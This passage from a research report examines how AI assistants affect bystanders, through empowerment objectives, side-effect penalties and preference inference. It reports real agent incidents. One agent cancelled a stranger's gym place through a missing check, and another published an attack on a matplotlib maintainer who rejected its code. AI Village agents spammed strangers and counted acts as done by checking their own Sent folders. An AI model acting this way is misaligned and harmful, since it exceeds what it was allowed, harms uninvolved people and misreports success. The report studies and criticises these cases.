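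The rates are also weak evidence of how often assistants would disempower people in an ordinary office or street. The program that generated the layouts started the user where boxes could block them in, and tried to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's route. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment only three steps ahead. Their bystanders never adapt, whereas an office worker who kept losing her usual meeting room would start booking earlier or complain.

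### Weighing the bystander against the user

One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected less. The assistant gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not establish the right weights.

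Adding the two scores also lets a gain for the user pay for a loss to the bystander. Suppose the user has 2 bits and the bystander has 1, and some action would give the user 4 bits and leave the bystander with none. The sum rises from 3 to 4, so the assistant takes the action. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a total that resists this:

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

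Here I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, the same action lowers the total from 0.42 to −0.09. The total would stay below zero however much the user gained, so no benefit to the user could justify taking the bystander's last bit. With ξ = 2, benefits to three other people who had 1 bit each couldn't justify it either.

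Heitzig and Potham also measure one person's power differently. They object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals and ignores human mistakes. Their measure takes a wide range of goals she might have, estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one given how people really behave, and combines the results. If she can choose between *k* goals and is sure to achieve whichever she picks, her power is log₂ *k* bits. The assistant needs a model of how people with a given goal act, but it doesn't form a belief about which goal she has.

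The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham point out that such an assistant might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. A 2025 paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, includes a learning experiment in a gridworld and calls for tests with real people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses an empowerment objective to train coding assistants, but only to benefit their own user.

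### Penalties for side effects

An older approach keeps the assistant's task the same but subtracts a penalty for disturbing anything else. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures disturbance by what the robot can no longer bring about. For every possible state of the world, the method compares how easily the robot can reach that state now with how easily it could have from a *baseline* state, then averages the losses. If breaking a vase puts 30 of 100 states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.3, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. With a suitable weight, the robot walks round a vase but still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

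The choice of baseline greatly affects bystanders. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the person's meal counts as a loss, because eating the sushi can't be undone. The robot therefore takes the sushi off the belt, which preserves the dish but deprives the person of their meal.

Comparing the present with a world in which the robot had never acted solves the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten anyway, but it can lead the robot to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase broke in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and follow the consequences of both forward. Doing nothing can still be a poor standard. A driver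 who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a car judged by that standard would face no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of other goals that the robot might have had. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises any action that changes how well the robot could pursue those goals:

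penalty = Σ | Q(action) − Q(doing nothing) |

Q is how well the robot could do at one of the other goals after the action. These goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in the tests. In one test, a person paced back and forth across the robot's route. A robot without the penalty walked into the person, while a robot with the penalty reached its destination without a collision. In another test, a pallet was moving towards a person. The full method left the pallet alone, but a version that used the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet.

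Both methods measure what the *robot* can still do, so they protect bystanders only when their interests happen to coincide with its abilities. If a robot walks off with the only key to a workshop, the robot can still get in, but everyone else is locked out. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because Turner and colleagues didn't want a robot to increase its abilities by avoiding shutdown. It might therefore penalise the robot as much for clearing a blocked pavement as for blocking it.

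*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested penalties on language-model agents that could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier edits seemed instead to let agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them. Both remedies depend on detecting the harm, which is easier when it breaks a software test than when it inconveniences a person.

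### Giving weight to other people's success

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes the assistant consider what others can achieve. When the assistant finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus a share of the reward others can expect from the state it leaves behind. A *caring coefficient* sets the size of that share.

In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to build a box, and every step carries a one-point penalty. Only the caring agent learns, while the other follows fixed rules.

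| Caring coefficient | Caring agent's score | Other agent's score | What the caring agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

Returning the key loses the agent 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so it is worthwhile if the coefficient on the other agent's points is above 1/90. Much of the harm that assistants do to bystanders may be similar, a large loss that a trivial effort would avoid. Raising the coefficient above 1 only changes which agent waits, and their combined score stays at −58.

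Caring about one bystander can also hurt another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. The agent walks around the garden if its coefficient for the gardener is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it also loses 50 points by building a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too.

The method still requires some inference, because the assistant needs probabilities for what other people value and how well they can obtain it. Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to get realistic probabilities. They also warn that people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an assistant may delay finishing its task to avoid the penalty for the state it would leave behind.

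### What people's arrangements reveal

An assistant may be able to infer some of what bystanders want from the state of the room. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves long before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

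The method applies inverse planning to a single snapshot. It simulates how a person, Alice, would have behaved under different preferences, and finds those that make the present state most probable. An intact vase is much more likely if Alice dislikes broken vases. The robot learns nothing about her preferences from the position of a toy train on a track, since the train moves regardless of what she wants.

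One test shows what inferring a person's goals adds to preserving options. A toy train runs on batteries, and one of its two spares is gone while the train is still running. The robot is told only to go to a door. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and put in the remaining battery. A robot using relative reachability treated using up the battery as a loss and let the train stop.

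The method failed when Alice's behaviour gave no evidence of her preferences. In another room, the vase was far from any route she would have taken, so the robot could not infer from the unbroken vase whether she cared about it, and broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided breaking it.

Bystanders make the inference harder. Shah and colleagues model one person, but a shared office reflects the habits of everyone who uses it, and a robot would have to work out who cares about what. People also differ in how much of their surroundings they can change. A wheelchair user may be unable to move the bins that block a pavement, and a robot that assumes people have arranged the street to suit themselves would infer that nobody minds the bins. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*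 (2021), applied the idea to more complex simulated robots and concluded that such evidence can't fully replace telling a robot what to do.

### Preserving options or inferring goals?

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches, but for the person being helped, not a bystander. Blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and an assistant moved the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials of each kind.

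| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates that include it | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates that don't | 92% | 55% |
| Treats every cell as a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

With a short and correct list of goals, inference got the person to the goal in fewer steps (2.6 instead of 4.8 from the centre). With a long or wrong list, the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made any progress. An assistant will seldom have a short and correct list for a bystander, so these results favour preserving bystanders' options when it knows little about them.

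Du and colleagues also tested a rough substitute for empowerment with 20 people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. They succeeded 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded keeping the craft controllable, compared with 17% when it didn't. But when that reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot's attempts to land and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere.

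An assistant can help a bystander by preserving his options. Suppose Priya's assistant needs a room for three people, and one large room and two small ones are free. It doesn't know what her colleague Tom will need. If his possible goals are to hold a small meeting or a large one, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives 1 bit if the assistant books a small room, because he can still do either, and 0 bits if it books the large room, because he can then hold only a small meeting. The assistant therefore books a small room, which leaves the large one free when Tom turns out to need it for an interview panel of ten.

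Counting the remaining rooms instead of goals would not have shown the difference, because two rooms remain whichever one the assistant books. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar objection to penalising lost empowerment. If a robot takes away one option and provides another, the empowerment score may not change, even if the person needed the option the robot took away.

Now suppose only the two small rooms are free, and Tom is interviewing an applicant who uses a wheelchair. Room 4 is step-free and Room 5 isn't. Tom can still hold a small meeting whichever room the assistant takes, so the scores are tied. If the assistant picks at random, half the time it will take Room 4 and the applicant won't be able to get into the room that's left. Adding "hold a step-free meeting" to the list of goals would make the assistant leave Room 4 free. An assistant can preserve Tom's options without knowing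 which goal he has, but whoever writes the list still has to think of that goal.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts with a wide range of goals and gives more weight to those that the evidence supports. For a bystander about whom it knows almost nothing, the weights should stay nearly equal. Once Tom has emailed about the applicant, the assistant should give that goal most of the weight, but keep some on the others in case it has misunderstood him. It should also notice when its help has stopped working. In Du and colleagues' failed trials, the person was standing next to a block on the goal, and an assistant that switched to the empowerment objective at that point would have moved the block out of the way.

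## What have software agents done to people who never asked for them?

In August 2026, an AI agent moved its user up the waiting list on an Australian gym-booking website by cancelling a stranger's place. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents on one's own computer, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. In a report to the user, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent said it had found that the site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, had "tested" this on the person in first place, and had moved the user from fourth to third.

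The agent could easily have inferred what the stranger wanted, since people at the top of a waiting list want a place, and being first entitles them to it. The missing check made the cancellation possible but didn't give the agent the right to do it. This is a plain case of bystander disempowerment, because the user moved up only because the stranger lost a place.

Two other cases are better documented, because the people affected found out and complained, and the operators replied.

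### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code, and he closed the request. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information and published an attack on him on its own blog, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), his first post about the incident.

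The agent's post attributed the rejection to his character. It claimed he felt threatened, was insecure and was protecting his territory, and it called the decision discrimination.

Shambaugh gave two other reasons in his next post. Matplotlib requires any contribution of new code to involve a human who understands the change, because low-quality AI contributions were using up its volunteers' time. He had also set this task aside for a newcomer to learn from, and took longer to describe it than he would have taken to fix it himself.

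The agent had cues to both reasons, because the policy was already in force and the task was labelled "good first issue", which software projects use for newcomers' work. The rejection was not evidence that the maintainer was insecure, because a maintainer who follows the policy closes such a request whatever he feels. If the agent had initially put the chance that rivalry was behind the decision at 2%, the rejection should not have changed that estimate.

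Even if the agent had guessed his motives correctly, the attack would not have been justified. Matplotlib's maintainers are entitled to decide what goes into matplotlib, and an agent that disagrees can make its case in the discussion of the code. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth adding.

Shambaugh was a counterparty while the agent was asking him to accept its code. Once the agent was writing about him for other readers, he was more like the neighbour in the landlord's letter, with the public in place of the landlord. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its post rather than to the full discussion. Ars Technica, a news site, then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that the site later admitted an AI tool had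 invented.

### What the agent's operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement reproduced on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and gave it little guidance after that. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints began, they told it to act more professionally and left it running. The Decoder reports that the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised. Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted.

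Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence that nobody instructed it, since the operator could have sent a message during those 8 hours.

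The operator also released the text file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right and, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant. The agent evidently didn't follow the last instruction. It could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

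The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. Its advice to stand firm is useful when an agent is arguing about whether its code runs faster, because that question has a right answer. But the file didn't distinguish such questions from decisions that belong to someone else, such as whether matplotlib should accept the code.

In a similar case, Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent from contributing. The agent then published several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

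### Unwanted thank-you notes

AI Village is a public experiment, run by the nonprofit Sage, in which AI agents have their own computers and email accounts and share a group chat. According to AI Village, its operators rarely intervene. They usually send one message to set a goal, then one to four more during the week.

In the week of 22 December 2025, ten agents had the goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as possible. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the opening message, which set the rule that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents replaced this confirmation with something they could check by themselves.

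*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one example from published logs. Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. It recorded the act as complete after checking that it had clicked "Send", that a "Message sent" notice had appeared, that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and that the new one was at the top. None of these checks involved Pike, who wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

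Another agent, GPT-5.2, emailed a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers and said no reply was needed. This was polite, but it discouraged a reply, the only response that could have shown whether the email was welcome.

The agents also overlooked cues about who wanted to hear from them. Claude found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub. According to AI Digest's summary, this works even when people's profiles hide their email addresses. Someone who hides an email address probably doesn't want email from strangers, so needing this trick to find it is a reason not to write.

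The same Claude-written summary, which may contain errors, counts 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop", and the software developer Dan Abramov replied that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'".

The agents had been emailing strangers for months. In October they wrote to more than 50 NGOs as part of a project to reduce poverty, and AI Digest records that none replied. In November they sent more than 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game. In a post that Willison quotes, Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest's *Village blog* counted about 300 emails sent to NGOs and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses.

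Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that the team hadn't really considered what to do about such emails until then, and that they should probably have stopped them during the poverty project. He thought the emails had wasted very little time but had drawn a more negative reaction than the team would have predicted.

Binksmith is probably right that little time was lost, since deleting an email takes seconds, but Pike was angry about receiving the email at all. Willison objects to agents contacting strangers without human review, regardless of the errors in these emails. He thinks a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

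### Good records, few ways to object

Willison could trace the email to Pike down to the second because AI Village publishes its agents' logs. But the recipients had no chance to refuse the emails before they arrived. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found a similar imbalance in 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about agents. It counted how many of the 63 documents clearly showed each of the functions that would let people hold an agent's operators to account. The last column of the table applies the same list of functions to AI Village's thank-you emails.

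| Function | Documents that clearly show it | AI Village's thank-you emails |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what the agent did | 37 | Detailed public logs |
| Pause for review before a consequential step | 6 | None before sending |
| Check by something independent of the agent | 4 | Agents checked their own Sent folders |
| Way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | No way to take back an email once someone has read it |
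| Way to challenge the action and get a review | 1 | Replying to the agent |

Only one document clearly showed a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI design in general rather than a particular agent. Recovery often meant restoring files or retrying a task, which doesn't help someone who has already received a message or lost a booking.

These counts are limited because one person coded the documents, the documents weren't a representative sample, and a company may have safeguards it doesn't describe in public. Many documents mentioned human review or feedback without explaining when it happened or who could use it, and the study classed these as partial. The counts therefore show what outsiders can find out, which still matters to someone who has just discovered that an agent did something to them.

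The study suggests that an affected person may need to know only what the agent did that involved them, whose authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible, and how to get a correction. AI Village's emails gave more of this information than the matplotlib agent did. They named the project, linked to it and said that the sender was an AI system. But they were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Shambaugh couldn't find out who was responsible for the matplotlib agent, and he still didn't know the operator's name after the operator chose to write to him.

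Asking a human to approve every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, and people who receive constant requests soon approve them without thinking. The study recommends saving human attention for steps that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect people other than the user. An email to a stranger is hard to reverse and likely to affect someone other than the user. Before an agent emailed 150 strangers, one person could review the plan in a minute without reading every message.

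Human review helps bystanders only if the reviewer thinks about them. The matplotlib agent brought comments to its operator, who told it to respond without asking. Chen and colleagues cite research on bargaining in which people who edited or rejected an AI's proposals sometimes left the other parties with worse options. Human approval is valuable because it makes somebody responsible for an action, but it doesn't guarantee that the action will be considerate.

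### How an assistant for one person reaches others

Public incidents are a poor guide to what usually happens, because an incident becomes public only when someone notices it and has an audience. The 58 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed cover less visible problems. The review identifies five ways an assistant built for one user comes to involve other people. The counts below come from the studies it lists for each, and some studies appear in more than one row.

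| How other people become involved | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| They use the same assistant | A family shares one account | 32 |
| The assistant contacts them for its user | It negotiates with a seller | 18 |
| Their data passes through the same technical system | Two users' sessions share a cache | 3 |
| The user's files contain information about them | An email mentions a friend | 6 |
| Sensors pick them up, or they are exposed to what the assistant does | A headset camera films people nearby | 9 |

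The people in the last two rows come closest to what this report calls bystanders, and those rows together cover only 14 of the 58 studies. Most people in the other rows at least know that an assistant is there. But the second row includes emails to strangers and the matplotlib agent's code request, so some of the people in it never wanted to deal with an assistant.

The review groups the risks into five kinds:

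- Assistants confuse who is speaking to whom. A nearby voice, for instance, can change a user's request.
- Information reaches the wrong people. An agent with access to someone's messages and calendar can also piece together sensitive facts about their friends.
- Group tasks go wrong, as when a scheduling agent commits to a plan before finding out whether everyone is free.
- Agents follow people who lack authority, or use resources that they shouldn't.
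- An assistant's presence disturbs relationships. In shared accounts, people have used one another's chat histories as material for arguments.

Across these groups, Chen and colleagues found 118 combinations of a situation and a risk. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 and had only suggested a response to 70. The remaining 16 had no response. These figures don't show how often assistants cause harm, because the review included a study only if it identified a risk.

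To protect people within range of a microphone or camera, researchers have built and tested filters that remove bystanders' voices or images before the model processes them. The review found only one tested approach to coordinating a group, in which assistants ask one another for missing information. It found no demonstrated method for turning several people's preferences into a plan that is both workable and fair, and nothing that reliably stops an invalid approval from leading to a real booking or payment.

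The filters are especially useful because they protect people without requiring the assistant to work out what each person wants. A passer-by may not mind being filmed, but removing their image rarely makes the assistant less useful to its user.

### Does loyalty to the user harm everyone else?

Chen and colleagues describe agents that, while bargaining for a user, revealed the user's negotiating limits or made concessions because the other side pushed them. Researchers have tested a remedy called a *loyalty scaffold*, a set of instructions that gives priority to the user's briefing, private limits and stated positions. Cues about who will read a message also help the agent distinguish its user from other people.

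An agent that loyally guards its user's position may also refuse reasonable requests. Suppose counterparties make 100 requests, of which 20 are attempts to extract the user's private limit and 80 are ordinary questions, such as when to deliver. An agent that refuses everything never leaks the limit, but it can't complete a sale. Another agent leaks the limit once and refuses 8 of the ordinary questions. A test that counts only leaks would rank the first agent higher, so a test of loyalty should also report how often the agent refuses requests it ought to grant.

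Training for loyalty could also weaken honesty, depending on what it rewards. Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle whose rear brake doesn't work. The buyer asks about the brakes, then asks for the lowest price the seller would accept. An honest answer to either question would lower the price by £60. If training rewards the agent only for the final price, it penalises both answers equally, and the agent learns to hide the faulty brake as readily as the seller's limit. The seller is entitled to keep the limit private, but the buyer could get hurt if nobody mentions the brake.

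A fixed reward for honesty wouldn't fully solve this problem. If the reward were worth £40, the agent would still do better by lying about a £60 fault. It is safer to rule out deception first and reward the agent only for results it gets its user without deceiving anyone, just as a car's planner can save time only by choosing among paths on which it can still stop. Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf sets this kind of limit. The bicycle example shows how the problem could arise, but not how often developers' training causes it.

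A less loyal agent wouldn't necessarily treat bystanders better. Chen and colleagues report a case in which an impersonator got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person. If the assistant had insisted on hearing from its real user, it would also have protected the person the claims were about. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied yielded to whoever was talking to them. Such agents tend to disadvantage people who are absent, as bystanders usually are.

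The gym and matplotlib cases involve a different failure. No counterparty was pressuring the gym agent, and it served its user at a stranger's expense. The matplotlib agent tried to overcome a refusal by harming the person who had refused. A scaffold that made either agent pursue its user's aims more persistently would have made things worse, unless it also limited what the agent could do to other people.

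### Can agents learn norms that nobody states?

Nobody had told the agents in AI Village not to email strangers, so they had to learn from experience that many people dislike it. More than 50 emails from their October campaign got no replies, which was some evidence of this.

An invented example shows how much the agent could have learned from that silence. Suppose half of recipients are pleased to get such an email, one in five of those who are pleased reply, and nobody else does. One unanswered email lowers the chance that its recipient was pleased from 50% to only 44%. But the chance of 50 unanswered emails in a row would be 0.5%, so an agent that started with these assumptions should have doubted them by then. Perhaps fewer people were pleased, pleased people seldom replied, or the emails hadn't arrived. Any of these would be a reason to stop and check before sending hundreds more.

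Explicit instructions worked much better. On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to send unsolicited emails to anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and they stopped their campaigns, according to AI Digest's summary. The agents then wrote a guide to kindness based on consent, to which GPT-5.1 contributed a line saying that kindness is just pressure if people can't decline it.

That sentence suggests that the models already had the relevant idea but hadn't applied it. Complaints about spam are common online, and a model that could write the guide on Friday could presumably have written it on Monday. If so, a prompt to consider the recipient before each email would have helped more than extra general knowledge about manners.

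The agents also seem to have interpreted the ban on emails narrowly at first. They began preparing contributions to open-source software, which would again have taken up the time of volunteers who hadn't asked for them. Binksmith then banned unsolicited code contributions and comments too, and the agents stopped again. A person who understood why the emails had annoyed people would probably have asked first whether the projects wanted help.

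This single episode doesn't show whether the complaints or the operators' new instructions changed the agents' behaviour, because both reached the agents at about the same time. A better test would give some agents only the complaints, others only the instructions, and let a third group watch how people treat one another's inboxes. The researchers could then measure whether each group avoided other kinds of unwanted contact, such as code contributions and blog comments.

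Watching others could also teach agents the wrong norm. The agents in AI Village reported their progress in a shared group chat, so each mostly saw other agents emailing strangers and counting the emails as successes. An agent that copied the behaviour around it would have concluded that this was normal. It would have needed to observe the recipients to learn what they wanted, but they mostly said nothing.

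### Compared with the woman at the kerb

A software agent can't see a stranger's posture or gaze, and the stranger is rarely active at the same time as the agent. But the cues it does have are often clearer than a glance. They include a written policy, a hidden address, a place on a waiting list and the word "Stop", and the agent can take as long as it needs to read them.

A software agent also has more time than a self-driving car. A car approaching a pedestrian must respond within a second or two, and even stopping can cause problems, as the power cut in San Francisco showed. But nobody is hurt if a thank-you email arrives a week late or not at all. When an agent can't tell whether a stranger would welcome an unrequested favour, doing nothing is usually a good choice.

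A rough calculation supports this for the AI Village emails. Suppose a welcome email does five times as much good as an unwelcome one does harm. Sending an email is then worthwhile if the chance that it is welcome exceeds about 17%. The agents had one clearly positive response to 157 acts. Even if only one in five pleased recipients replied, that suggests about five pleased people, or 3%, so the emails would have done more harm than good even with this weighting in their favor.

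No general right of way covers inboxes or code projects, but strangers have some specific entitlements that work like one. Maintainers can refuse code, people on a waiting list can keep their places, and anyone can tell an agent to stop emailing them. An agent should respect these entitlements without first estimating whether the person will object, just as a car should stop at a zebra crossing.

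A software agent's biggest advantage over a car is that it can ask people what they want, but a question to a stranger is also an unsolicited message. Asking works best where people have already invited contact. The matplotlib agent could have asked in the project's discussion whether the task was open to AI contributors, though it could also have found the answer in the project's policy. The AI Village agents eventually built a prototype web form so that people who wanted help could contact them first. They asked Binksmith to approve it but got no answer before the week's work ended.

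A complete ban on contacting strangers would go too far for agents in general. If an agent finds a security flaw in somebody's software, the maintainer would probably want to know, and many projects publish an address for such reports. The agent should use that address, identify its operator and send one message. It also needs a limit on how many people it sends the same message to, because an agent that misjudges what people want can write to hundreds of them before the first one complains. For messages that aren't urgent, it could start with five people and wait for their replies. If it hears nothing, it could ask its user before writing to anyone else.
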